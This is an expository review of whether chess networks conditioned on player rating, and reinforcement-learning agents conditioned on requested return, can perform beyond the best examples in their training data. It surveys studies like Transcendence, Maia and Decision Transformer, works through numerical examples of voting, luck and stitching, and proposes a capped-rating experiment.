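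These results suggest that the rating mostly affects how the network uses information it has regardless of the rating. In earlier work, Tang and colleagues found that probes could detect facts close to the rules, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, equally well at every rating. But Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position became easier to detect as the rating rose. Judging who stands better requires combining many facts, so the rating may affect how the network combines them as well as how it uses the result.

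If a low rating hides ability, a rating above the training range might release ability that the highest familiar rating still hides. The experiment does not show whether this happens, because Jiao and colleagues used only positions that Maia-2 gets right at its top setting. A test would need positions that Maia-2 gets wrong even at that setting. Bringing out the hidden ability also required training the output layers on the correct answers, which someone who merely types a higher number does not supply. Each retrained layer was good only at its own concept. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original network at every setting above the lowest band.

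In Maia-3, the rating also changes where in the network the computation happens. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied a version with eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares of the board. Litman switched off each of the 128 heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed, repeating this at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. The average layer of the heads, weighted by the size of their effects, measures how deep in the network the computation takes place.

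The moves were forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. On positions where the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating, the average depth grew by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece, and increased at each of the 18 steps. For knight forks, one head in an early layer contributed about the same amount throughout, while two heads in later layers became four to eight times as influential and ended up with 30 percent of the total effect. One of these later heads seems to follow the pattern of a knight's move.

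The size of the steps matters most for a request above the range. For knight forks, going from 700 to 800 deepened the computation by 0.169 layers, and going from 2400 to 2500 deepened it by only 0.013. For pawn forks, the last step added 0.002 layers, which is indistinguishable from zero. If every further 100 points added another 0.013 layers for knight forks, a setting of 3500 would add 0.13, less than the first step did. Scarce data near 2500 can't be the whole reason the steps shrink, because most of the shrinking had happened by 1300, where games are plentiful.

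This agrees with the flattening in Allie's results, though depth of computation is a poor measure of playing strength. Litman found the same shift for blunders, which the network becomes less likely to play as the rating rises, so deeper computation at 3500 would not indicate better moves. Litman measured only up to a rating of 2500, and repeating the measurements up to 5000 would require only different inputs to the same frozen network.

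### Requests above the range

No research paper, model card or forum post appears to report how strongly a chess model plays when its rating is set above all those in its training games. The closest published result is for ratings below the training range. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) adds an English-reading module to an unchanged network from the chess engine Leela, so that users can describe the strength they want in words. The training data contained no ratings below 600, and when the model was asked for ratings far below that, its predictions moved partly back towards stronger play. Siu and Istead think the Leela network was still affecting the predictions where the added module had learned too little to override it.

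The same mechanism could give a misleading result at the other end. If a request for a 3500 rating weakened the module's influence, the program might play more like Leela and become much stronger. This would look like extrapolation from human games, but the added strength would come from Leela, which was already part of the program.

Hobbyists have also released models with rating inputs, and they tend to make generous claims for them. *Chessformer v0* describes strength as "a dial" and states that the model plays like a 2800 when given that rating. Its published evidence is 44.4 percent accuracy at predicting human moves after training on about 100,000 games, and it reports no matches. *Chess-Bot-3000 250M* (Hauser) has a separate token for every 100 points from 0 to 3500. Its model card charts results against Stockfish at various levels but gives none for a rating above those in the training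 data. Lichess ratings reach only about 3400, according to Siu and Istead, so the 3500 token probably never appeared in a game and is still untrained.

Anyone can try asking Maia-3 for more skill than its training data contain. The program that CSSLab released lets users set the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the temperature, where zero means always playing the most likely move. Games against Stockfish with Maia-3's rating set to 2600, 3000 and 3500 would show whether its play gets better, levels off or gets worse. The result would be hard to interpret, however, because Maia-3's data have no clear upper end and there are no people rated 3500 to compare it with.

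### The experiment that is missing

Excluding stronger players' games from the training data would solve both problems. A researcher could discard every Lichess game in which either player is rated above 2000 and leave the ratings on the rest unchanged. A network trained on these games, with a blended encoding like Maia-3's, would accept 2200, 2400 or 3500 as input even though its training data contained no ratings above 2000. Unlike 3500-rated players, 2400-rated players exist in large numbers, so the researcher would know how the network should play when asked for 2400.

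The main measurement is a series of matches against an engine of fixed strength, for example Stockfish examining a set number of positions per move. The engine should be set so that the network scores about half when told the player's rating is 2000, because a score near half is the most sensitive to small changes in strength. The games should start from many different openings, because a network that always plays its most likely move could otherwise repeat the same game. With 1,000 games per setting, the margin of error is about 22 rating points either way, which is small enough to detect a modest gain.

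A model's strength can fall well short of the rating it is given, even within the training range, so matching that rating can't be the standard for success. Allie played at 2136 when asked for 2500, and Li and Jiang's network gained 130 points when its label was raised by 1,400. The researcher should first measure how much strength each extra 100 points of label adds below the cap, say from 1400 to 2000, and then see whether strength keeps rising at that rate above the cap, levels off or falls.

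The researcher could use the discarded games to test whether the network plays like stronger people, which matches alone would not show. If the network predicts the moves of real 2400-rated players better when set to 2400 than when set to 2000, it has inferred something true about players it never saw. Comparing the quality of its moves in the opening, middlegame and endgame would also show whether a high rating label merely makes it follow memorised opening theory for longer.

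The experiment would need several controls. The researcher should test every setting twice, once sampling moves at random from the network's predicted probabilities and once always playing the most likely move. Removing the strong games also shrinks the training data, so a second network should train on the same number of games without the cap. Each network should be trained several times from different random starts, because the image generators of Sethi and colleagues differed widely on unseen angles when only the random start changed. Since the opponent's rating is also an input, it would be worth running the matches once with that rating at 2000 and once with it equal to the player's.

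New Lichess accounts start at 1500, so a master's first games on a new account are labeled with an average player's rating. A rating cap of 2000 would let these games through, and the network could learn strong play directly from them, which could spoil the result. Large rating changes are typical of accounts whose rating hasn't settled, and the public archive records the change from each game, so the researcher could use these changes to filter out most of the mislabeled games.

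Repeating the whole procedure with caps at 1600 and 2400 would also help. The step from 2000 to 2400 may resemble the step from 1600 to 2000 in ways that the step from the best human play to 3500 does not. If the gain above the cap shrinks each time the cap rises, the prospects for 3500 are poor. Training at this scale takes little computing. Li and Jiang trained a network of 28 million parameters on about 10 million games in roughly two and a half hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Training from ten random starts at each of three caps would take about 75 hours on the same chip, not counting the matches.

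## Chess models that beat every player they learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind Allie, trained three chess networks only on games by players below a rating cap. Two of the three became stronger than anyone whose games they had learned from. The networks took no rating as input, so nobody could have asked them for more skill. Showing that a model outplays everyone in its training data is therefore not enough to show that a high rating label improved its play.

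### Three networks with a rating cap

The researchers filtered about a billion Lichess games from 2023 to train three networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each network has 50 million parameters and receives a game as text, one character at a time. It isn't given the board or the rules, so it has to infer where the pieces stand from the text.

The researchers used Stockfish at three reduced strengths as opponents. Several hundred games against the Maia bots on Lichess gave these levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of 45 to 59 points. Each network then played 100 games against each level and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. They repeated this at temperatures from 0.001, where the network almost always plays its most likely move, to 1.5, where its choices are more random than its own probabilities.

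At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than the best of those players. The first two networks improved on their players only at low temperatures.

These ratings are less precise than you would expect from 300 games. A player rated 1450 should score about 36 percent against the weakest Stockfish level, 9 percent against the middle one and 2 percent against the strongest, so nearly all the information comes from the 100 games against the weakest level. That leaves a margin of roughly 70 points either way, plus the uncertainty in Stockfish's own rating. The gain of about 450 points over the cap of 1000 is far outside this margin, and the gain of 200 points over the cap of 1300 is outside it by less. The forfeit rule probably understates the gain,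 since at a temperature of 0.001 the model's five attempts are nearly always the same move. Strong players on new accounts are unlikely to explain the gains, because new accounts start with ratings above the lower two caps.

The idea came from Maia. Zhang and Malach (2024) write in a blog post on the same work that the Maia network trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at around 1500. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues had already offered an explanation in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They compare playing this network to playing a committee of 1100-rated players who average out one another's idiosyncratic mistakes.

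Combining many players' choices helps less as the players improve. The bot trained on 1100-rated players has a Lichess rating of 1510 in rapid games, which give each side about ten minutes. The bot trained on 1900-rated players is rated 1751, lower than the players it learned from. The two groups of players are 800 points apart, but the bots are only about 240 apart. The stronger bot does better in faster games, as it did in the Allie experiment, probably because people have less time to find its mistakes.

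### From imitation to a vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues first proved that imitation alone cannot produce the gain. Suppose k players wrote the data and each is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. With unlimited data, the network that minimises the training loss reproduces their average,

f(move | position) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(move | position),

where fᵢ is the probability that player i makes the move. Sampling from this average is the same as picking one of the players at random before every move. If R stands for the average quality of the moves, then

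R(f) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ),

because an average can't exceed its largest term. This is their Proposition 1, and it holds however large the network is.

The proof assumes that strong and weak players are equally common in every position. If players appear more often in the positions they handle well, the average gives their moves more weight there and can beat each of them overall. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tested this with simulated experts who each knew 1 or 10 percent of a set of invented facts. A language model trained on their writing answered almost perfectly when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

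Lowering the temperature shifts probability from unlikely moves to likely ones. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. As T approaches zero, only the most likely move is left. Because the average weights every player equally, this is the move that would win a vote in which each player split one ballot among the moves. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that if always playing that move beats the best player, then so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

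Take a position with 31 legal moves and five players who each find the best move 40 percent of the time. When they miss it, they choose evenly among the other 30 moves, so each wrong move has a probability of 2 percent. A network that imitates them perfectly also finds the best move 40 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, and the best move gets

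0.4² / (0.4² + 30 × 0.02²) = 0.16 / 0.172, or about 93 percent.

At a temperature near zero, the best move gets almost 100 percent of the probability. Training on one such player would have been enough, because that player already chooses the best move more often than any other move.

Variety among the players matters when each has a bad habit. Suppose each of five players finds the best move 40 percent of the time, plays one favourite mistake 50 percent of the time, and spreads the remaining 10 percent over other moves. Copying any one player's most likely move would then always produce the mistake. If the five favourite mistakes are all different, averaging the players gives the best move 40 percent and each mistake 10 percent, so the most likely move is always the best one.

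If three of the five players share the same mistake, it gets 30 percent of the vote and the best move still wins with 40 percent. If four share it, the two moves tie at 40 percent. If all five share it, the mistake gets 50 percent and the network plays it every time, so the vote does worse in that position than any of the players, who would each have found the best move 40 percent of the time.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* uses simulated experts to show how much a model can gain when the experts it learns from make independent errors. In one test, each of 100 experts was right about 20 percent of the facts and gave random wrong answers about the rest. At temperature 1 the model was right about as often as a single expert, but when it gave its most likely answers, it was right more than 80 percent of the time.

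Chess players' errors are independent enough for the same effect to show up in real games. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had the network trained on players rated up to 1000 play 100 games at a temperature of 0.001. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and compared their chances of winning with that of the move played, as estimated by Stockfish. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average. Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions, where a single weak player would typically have blundered. In some of these, the gain was more than 5 points.

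### Why the third network did not improve

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think the players below 1500 were too much alike. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They measured how much players' choices varied in the same position and found that they varied less as the rating cap rose. The measure covers only about 3,000 positions that each came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, so it leaves out nearly all of the middlegame.

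Another explanation is that the network itself can't play much above a 1500 rating. The games under the highest cap include all those under the lower two, yet all three networks finished at about the same level. If the network were the limit, other networks of this size and design should also stop there.

*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) provides a partial check. It describes a chess network of 210 million parameters trained on games by players rated 1800 or higher. Badanin played the base version against the network capped at 1500, with both sides always choosing their likeliest legal move, which rules out forfeits. The capped network won 7 of 200 games, drew 30 and lost 163, a deficit of 363 points. Chess-GPT, which is the same size as the capped network and also receives games as text, lost to CHSM8 by only 166 points. A network of that size can therefore play about 200 points better than the capped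 one did, and the difference must come from its training games or training method. The comparison doesn't show that training on more varied players would have made up the difference.

### The baseline for a high label

The gain comes entirely from how the researchers sampled the moves. It isn't extrapolation, because the capped networks have no rating input that could be set above the range they learned from.

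A network trained without rating labels on games by players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450 just by playing its likeliest moves. This gain can easily be mistaken for extrapolation. If a network with a rating input were trained on the same kind of data and played at 1450 when set to 1500, it would look as if it had inferred how 1500-rated players play. Only a comparison with the same network set to 1000 can distinguish the two explanations.

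The comparison must use the likeliest move on both sides because a high rating label can act like a low temperature. Suppose that strong and weak players usually favour the same move, but strong players choose it more consistently. The network then learns to put more probability on that move as the rating rises. If this trend continues above the training range, a setting of 1500 will make the network play better under ordinary sampling. The advantage disappears when both settings play their likeliest move, because that move is the same for both. Allie also gained strength from always playing its likeliest move, so this could plausibly happen in networks with a rating input.

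Small differences in temperature can also change which model wins. Li and Jiang compared two versions of one network, one from earlier in training and one from later. At a temperature of 0.1 the earlier version won 49 games to 28, but at 0.3 the later one was slightly ahead, 43 to 39. Testing labels at a single temperature could therefore give a misleading ranking.

### Errors that survive the vote

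A vote can only select moves that players already make. A network that always picks the most popular move could be far stronger than any one player by avoiding individual players' mistakes, yet still miss every idea that most players miss. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes being better overall than the best human from beating, on every question, whichever human answers that question best. Averaging out errors and combining specialists can achieve the first, but Cunningham argues that the second needs something more, such as better assumptions about how to fill the gaps between known answers.

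How far a model can surpass the people it learned from depends on how many errors those people share. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* illustrates the optimistic view with a 1906 contest to guess an ox's weight, which the statistician Francis Galton studied. The median of 787 guesses at the fair was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. A reader commenting below the article objects that most human error might come from shared bias, which averaging can't remove.

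Chess players share many of their errors. Maia predicted about a quarter of serious blunders exactly, meaning that it considered the blunder the most likely move. In those positions, a vote among players would choose the blunder.

Li and Jiang measured the overlap between their own network's blunders and those of human players on 314,418 positions from bullet games. They counted a move as a blunder if it lost more than a pawn's worth of advantage. The network blundered in 49.2 percent of the positions where the human had blundered, though not necessarily with the same move, and in 6.6 percent of the others. Its overall rate was 12.5 percent. These figures imply that the humans blundered in about 14 percent of the positions, so copying thousands of players had removed very few of the blunders.

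Some positions are hard for everyone. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied endgames with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the correct result of every move. Its main data were 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an online server. For each position, the paper calculated the share of legal moves that throw away a win or a draw. Raising that share by 20 percentage points increased the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. In a few common positions, stronger players even blundered more often than weaker ones. But the study counted every move that spoils the result as a blunder, so it doesn't show whether players tended to choose the same wrong move, which would make a vote among them fail.

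The blogger jk_182, in *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, gave 20,552 Lichess puzzles to three Maia networks, trained on players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900. Their performance ratings were 1411, 1434 and 1435, counting a puzzle as solved if the first move was right, so training on stronger players made little difference. In an earlier test on ordinary positions, the networks usually chose the same move, right or wrong. Either the most common moves of 1900-rated players miss much the same tactics as those of 1100-rated players, or a network of this kind can't find those tactics in a single pass. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help in either case.

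### Weak and strong players in one network

Li and Jiang trained their final network on Lichess games by players rated from about 600 to 2800, so it had much stronger players to learn from. Training on strong players alone had made their network weaker, and using a larger network did not solve the problem. A network with 58 million parameters, trained on players rated above 2000, played 20 games against a network half its size trained on players of all levels. The larger network lost 9 games and drew 11.

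The researchers used probes to check how well the networks track the board. The probes identified the contents of a square correctly 93.4 percent of the time in the network trained on all levels and 92.3 percent in the network trained on strong players. The networks scored almost equally on standard positions, so the gap came from the unusual positions that weak players produce.

Weighting strong games 20 to 1 kept the weak players' positions in the data but cut their share of the training signal from about 70 to about 5 percent. Li and Jiang trained a small and a large network, each with and without this weighting. The large networks were also trained on five times as many games, so the effects of size and data are mixed.

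| Network | Illegal moves | Human moves predicted | Score against the small, unweighted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (28 million parameters), unweighted | 1.06% | 46.5% | – |
| Small, weighted | 1.13% | 47.0% | 58.5% |
| Large (120 million parameters), unweighted | 0.22% | 50.85% | 56.5% |
| Large, weighted | 0.26% | 51.2% | 79.0% |

Enlarging the network or putting more weight on good moves adds roughly 45 to 60 rating points over the small, unweighted network, and doing both adds about 230. Li and Jiang's explanation is that strength depends on the weaker of two abilities, following the board and choosing a good move. The larger network follows the board well enough to benefit from the extra weight on good moves.

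The large, weighted network reached a rating of 2570 in Lichess bullet, with 149 wins, 74 losses and 30 draws. That puts it in the top 1 percent of active bullet players, so it is stronger than nearly all the people it learned from. But the best of them were rated around 2800, so it did not meet the standard that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues set, which is to beat the best source.

Some of the shortfall comes from errors that no player made. Combining many players' choices cannot correct a mistake that occurs because the network tracks the board incorrectly. When the network played against itself, 19.5 percent of the games reached a point after which severe mistakes became much more frequent, compared with 63.2 percent for the small, unweighted network. Li and Jiang attribute this increase in mistakes to positions with too few examples in the training data, where one error leads to more unusual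 positions and further errors.

Training on a world-class player's games hasn't produced a network as strong as that player either. Badanin further trained a stronger version of CHSM8 on the games of 14 elite players, one at a time. For 13 of them, the resulting network predicted the player's moves better than before, but its strength stayed within 40 points of the starting network. The network trained on the games of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, moved closest to its player and lost 40 points. Li and Jiang tried the same with 60,000 of Nakamura's games and gained 50 to 100 points, which still leaves their network well below him. Near the top of human play, these networks are weaker than the players they learn from, even when they train on those players' own games. A label set above the best human rating would have to make up that deficit before the network could play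 better than the best human.

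## Agents asked for a higher score than any on record

A chess rating summarises many games, but in robot control and video games, researchers usually label each attempt with the total reward the agent collected during it. A request for a given total is easy to check, because researchers can ask an agent for 500 points, let it play and count the points it gets.

### Training on the score of each attempt

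In most reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, the agent estimates the reward that follows each action on average and picks the action with the highest estimate. Return-conditioned learning skips this estimate. Researchers take a log of good and bad attempts and label each step with the reward still to come. If an attempt earned 2, 0 and 5 points in its three steps, the labels are 7, 5 and 5. A network then learns to predict each action from the situation and the label, much as Allie predicts a move from the game and the rating. To use the network, someone enters the total reward they want as the first label. The program subtracts each reward as the agent earns it, so the label always shows how much of the requested total remains.

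The idea dates from 2019. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists upside-down reinforcement learning, by Schmidhuber and by Srivastava and colleagues, among the early examples. It is called "upside-down" because the network takes the reward as an input instead of predicting it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace the approach to this work and to a similar proposal, reward-conditioned policies. Both were meant for agents that keep practising. Such an agent can try for a score that is too high, record the lower score it gets and train on that result. Most later work trains on a fixed log, so the agent can't correct its bad responses to high requests this way.

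*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treated the problem as a kind of language modelling. Its network processes a sequence of remaining returns, situations and actions as GPT processes words, and predicts the next action. Emmons and colleagues then developed RvS, which does something similar with plain feedforward networks. Others have used diffusion models, where a guidance scale can amplify the request. The same method can produce engineering designs if the label is a design's measured performance.

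### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on four Atari video games (Breakout, Qbert, Pong and Seaquest) and on simulated robots that run, hop and walk. They varied the return they requested over a wide range and measured the average return the agent achieved. The achieved return rose with the requested return on every task, and nearly matched it on Pong and two of the robot tasks.

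In Seaquest, the agent could beat the best attempt in its training data when asked for a higher return. The paper's text names only this game as an example of extrapolation, though Chen and colleagues add Qbert on their project page. They don't name any game in which the return levelled off, but their settings offer a clue. For their main results, they requested about five times the highest return in the data in Qbert and Seaquest, and only about the highest return in Breakout and Pong. Pong left little room to ask for more, because a game ends when one side reaches 21 points.

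It is hard to say how far the Seaquest and Qbert agents exceeded their data, because the requests and the final scores seem to be in different units. A model that imitated the log without any request also scored above the maximum those requests imply, and a model that copies the average attempt shouldn't beat the best one. If the same mismatch affects the plotted curves, they make the achieved returns look too high relative to the data.

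### Models that barely respond to the request

Later tests found weaker control. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared several models on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. On its scale, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "medium" logs come from a half-trained agent, the "medium-replay" logs contain the attempts such an agent made while learning, and the "medium-expert" logs add an expert's attempts to the medium logs. For each robot, Yang and Zhang requested scores from the bottom of the scale to the top, ran 30 attempts per request, and measured the typical gap (root mean square) between requested and achieved scores.

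The gap was 21.4 points on average for Decision Transformer. It was larger for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, where Yang and Zhang saw almost no response to the request. On the medium log it was 29.2 points. To put that in context, consider a model that scored 42.6, Decision Transformer's benchmark score on this log, whatever the request. With requests spread evenly from 0 to 100, its gap would be

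√(100²/12 + (50 − 42.6)²) ≈ 29.8.

A model that followed every request up to 42.6 and then levelled off would have a gap of about 25. Decision Transformer was therefore much closer to ignoring the request than to behaving this way.

The log probably explains some of this. One half-trained agent made all the attempts in it, so their totals differ little and mostly for reasons unrelated to skill. A network can learn what a label means only from contrasts in the data, as Li and Jiang found with their chess network when they almost removed the influence of weak players. On the HalfCheetah log that includes expert attempts, Decision Transformer's gap was 19.8 points. It would have been about 47 if the model had stayed at its benchmark score of 86.8.

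*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) treats the weak influence of the request as a flaw in the network's design. To fix it, according to Yang and Zhang, the method adds another attention layer to every block of the network. In their comparison, this reduced the average gap only from 21.4 to 18.6. The method had the smallest gap of any model on one log (6.5) and the largest on another (50.2).

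A model can also score well because it disregards the requested score. QT and QCS, two variants that use value estimates to steer the network towards better actions, reached benchmark totals of 808.6 and 812.3 over nine logs, against 685.4 for Decision Transformer. However, their gaps between requested and achieved scores were larger, at 34.2 and 32.8 points. Yang and Zhang attribute this to training that pushes the agent towards the highest-value action regardless of the target. The chess results also showed that a model can play well without following the label.

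### Higher requests help until they hurt

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked RvS for 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 times the expert's level, on a scale where 0 is a random agent's return and 1 is the expert's. As the request rose, the total score over nine D4RL logs went from 490.6 to 523.7, then fell to 502.7. When the logs with expert attempts are added up separately from the rest, the two groups show opposite trends.

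| Logs | Request 0.7 | Request 0.9 | Request 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three logs with expert attempts | 215.5 | 256.4 | 303.9 |
| Six logs without | 275.1 | 267.3 | 198.8 |
| All nine | 490.6 | 523.7 | 502.7 |

When the data included expert play, asking for slightly more than the expert's return gave the best result, about 101 points per log. That request was only slightly above the scores of most good attempts, and the agent played like the expert. When the data came from half-trained agents, the same request was far above nearly every recorded score, and performance was more than a quarter lower than with the lowest request.

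The clearest case of a request doing harm is on HalfCheetah's medium log, where RvS's score fell from 43.1 to 36.8 to 25.5 as the requested return rose. An agent that imitates the same log without any request scores 41.8, according to Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*. Asking RvS for more than the expert's return therefore gave a worse result than imitation with no request.

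As the requested score rises, Decision Transformer mostly stops responding, while RvS keeps responding and gets worse. Xu and colleagues found that feedforward networks extrapolate in a straight line, which could explain the difference. In RvS, a feedforward network, this would push a robot's motors towards extreme settings, while normalisation would limit the effect in Decision Transformer. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two models also differ in other ways.

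### When the best scores come from luck

Almost nothing in the robot simulators is random except the starting position. In most other settings, a request for a high score can lead the network to copy a gamble, as in the two-action example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. A second two-action example shows what happens when the requested score is also higher than any in the data.

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A always scores 10. Action B scores 100 one time in twenty and otherwise 0, so it averages 5. In a log with 1,000 uses of each, every A is labeled 10, about 50 of the Bs are labeled 100, and the rest are labeled 0. A network trained on this log learns that the label 100 always goes with B. When asked for 100, it chooses B every time and averages 5, half of what it would score if asked for 10.

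The data give no guidance on a request for 150, because no attempt scored 150. If the network continues the trend between 10 and 100, it picks B and still averages 5. If it reverts to the average behaviour in the log, it picks each action half the time and averages 7.5, so ignoring the request would be better than extending the trend.

Longer attempts don't solve the luck problem. Suppose each attempt consists of 20 choices, and the log contains 1,000 attempts by an agent that always picks A and 1,000 by an agent that always picks B. The A agent earns exactly 200 every time. The B agent averages 100, but in about 75 of its attempts it hits the prize three or more times and earns at least 300. Every attempt above 200 therefore comes from the worse agent, and the best total on record is most likely 500. If asked for 500, the network starts with B. Asking for 200 works much better. The network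 then starts with A about 84 percent of the time, because about 1,190 attempts earned that total and 1,000 of them were by the A agent.

A request can also go outside the range of the data partway through an attempt. An agent that asks for 500 and misses the prize 16 times still has 500 to earn with four choices left, which is more than four prizes are worth. The logs include attempts that earned 500 from the first step, but none could have earned 500 in the last four choices.

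Some remedies label each attempt with an average, as a chess rating already does. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe ESPER, which groups similar attempts and labels each one with its group's average return. Another method, the Q-learning Decision Transformer, replaces the recorded returns with value estimates. Wang and colleagues point out that both methods share a weakness, since the label someone enters when using the agent may not match the labels from training.

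### What the guarantee requires

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when return-conditioned learning does succeed. Their bound on the errors of a network with limited data covers only part of the problem. A second theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect network, and asks how far the achieved return can still fall short of the request. The shortfall is at most

ε (1/α + 2) H².

H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. α is the share of attempts that earned the requested return, taken from the starting situation where that share is smallest. ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its normal result. The theorem also requires the program to subtract each reward from the requested return.

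The bound is useful only when unexpected results are rare. With 10 steps and one attempt in ten reaching the requested score, an unexpected result at one step in 100 gives a maximum shortfall of 0.01 × 12 × 100 = 12. The agent can earn at most 10, so this guarantees nothing. If unexpected results happen at one step in 10,000, the shortfall is at most 0.12.

If the environment has no randomness, the shortfall is zero for any return that a positive share of the recorded attempts earned, so the agent gets exactly the return requested. For a return above the best attempt's, α is zero and this bound gives no guarantee either.

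When outcomes depend partly on chance, asking for a lower score doesn't always make the method work. In another of their examples, the good action gives a return of 1 with high probability and the bad action does so with low probability, but the agent that produced the log rarely chose the good one. Suppose it chose the good action 10 percent of the time, and that the good action succeeds 90 percent of the time and the bad one 10 percent. Successes with the good action then make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent of all attempts, and successes with the bad action also make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always picking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return on record is 0, so asking for a lower return wouldn't help.

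Even in a task without chance, a log may need an enormous number of attempts before it contains a score worth requesting. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task in which the agent first picks one of two routes. One action on each route gives a reward, which is 1 per step on the better route and 0.5 on the worse. The agent that made the log took the rewarded action only one time in ten on the better route, but half the time on the worse one, and after a single miss it received no further reward.

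With 20 steps, the worse route can earn a total reward of at most about 10. Most attempts that earned any given total up to 10 took the worse route, so an agent asked for such a total will tend to take it too. Only totals above 10 indicate the better route, and these require at least ten rewarded actions in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance, which fewer than one attempt in ten billion achieves. In general, the number of attempts needed grows like 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps. A method that estimates the value of single steps needs only enough examples of each step, which the log supplies quickly.

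### Joining the good parts of different attempts

An agent could beat every attempt on record without any new skill by combining the first half of one attempt with the second half of another. Researchers call this stitching. Methods that estimate value can stitch because they work backwards, finding the best continuation from each situation and crediting it to every step that leads there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that return-conditioned agents can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data.

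A small example shows why "in general" matters. Attempts A and B start in the same place and pass through the same midpoint. A earns 50 before the midpoint and 40 after it, for a total of 90. B earns 20 and then 60, for a total of 80. Following A to the midpoint and B from there would earn 110.

Someone asks an agent for a total score of 110, which is higher than any on record. Recorded attempts that began with the first route scored 90 in total, and those that began with the second scored 80. A network that continues this trend takes the first route and earns 50, leaving 60 still to earn. Some recorded attempts earned 60 from the midpoint by taking the better second half, so the agent does the same and finishes with 110.

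Now suppose the first attempt earned only 10 after the midpoint, for a total of 60. Joining the better halves would still earn 110, but the second route now has the higher recorded total, so a request for 110 sends the agent that way. It earns 20 by the midpoint, which leaves 90 of the request. No attempt ever earned more than 60 from there, so the agent finishes with 80 at best. The request and the highest possible total are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the route with the better first half happens to have the higher recorded total.

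Decision Transformer faces a further difficulty because it also reads the preceding steps. In the favourable case, when an agent reaches the midpoint by the first route with 60 still to earn, its history never appeared with that label in the training data. The Elastic Decision Transformer shortens the history when the earlier steps are unhelpful, so that the agent can switch to a better attempt.

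Chen and colleagues reported successful stitching in a simple test. They trained their model on random walks through a network of points, then asked for a high return, which meant a short path to a target. The model found optimal paths even though many paths in the data were poor. This is consistent with the theory, because the method can succeed when higher recorded returns go with better actions, and random walks on a small network will often include good routes from many of the points.

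### Asking for the most that the data support

If asking for too high a return can do harm and asking for too low a return wastes good examples, an obvious remedy is to ask for the highest return on record. Liu and colleagues' program does this at every step. It discards the running total and requests the highest return that any recorded attempt went on to earn from the current situation.

In the favourable example, this program starts with a request for 90, takes the first route and earns 50. Subtracting the 50 already earned would normally leave a request for 40, but someone in the log earned 60 from the midpoint, so the program raises the request to 60 and also reaches 110. In the unfavourable example, it starts with a request for 80, takes the second route and ends with 80. Liu and colleagues prove that the rule does at least as well as any ordinary request from the log, and that it can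 find the best route the data contain by looking further ahead for the best combination.

In a task with countless situations, two attempts may never pass through the same one. Liu and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the upper end of the recorded returns, and they compare two kinds of estimate, an expectile and a quantile. An expectile is a lopsided average, so it can be a return that no attempt earned. If all the attempts from a situation earned either 0 or 100, an expectile might be 95, and the request would again lie outside the data. A quantile, such as the value that 99 percent of attempts do not exceed, is a recorded return.

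They tested the idea in a simulated maze. Some attempts went from the left straight to the goal, while others started at the bottom and moved up without reaching it. To reach the goal from the bottom, an agent had to combine parts of both kinds of attempt. When 10 percent of the attempts reached the goal, a setting of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1 percent did, the setting had to rise to 0.99, and 0.90 failed.

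This solution conflicts with the remedy for luck. In the log with actions A and B, 2.5 percent of the attempts earned 100. At a setting of 0.95, the estimate is 10 and the agent picks A. At 0.99, the estimate is 100 and it picks B, which earns half as much on average. A setting that finds a rare good attempt also finds a rare lucky one, and the agent can't tell them apart from the returns alone. Liu and colleagues proved that the quantile version finds the best policy, but their proof assumes an environment without chance.

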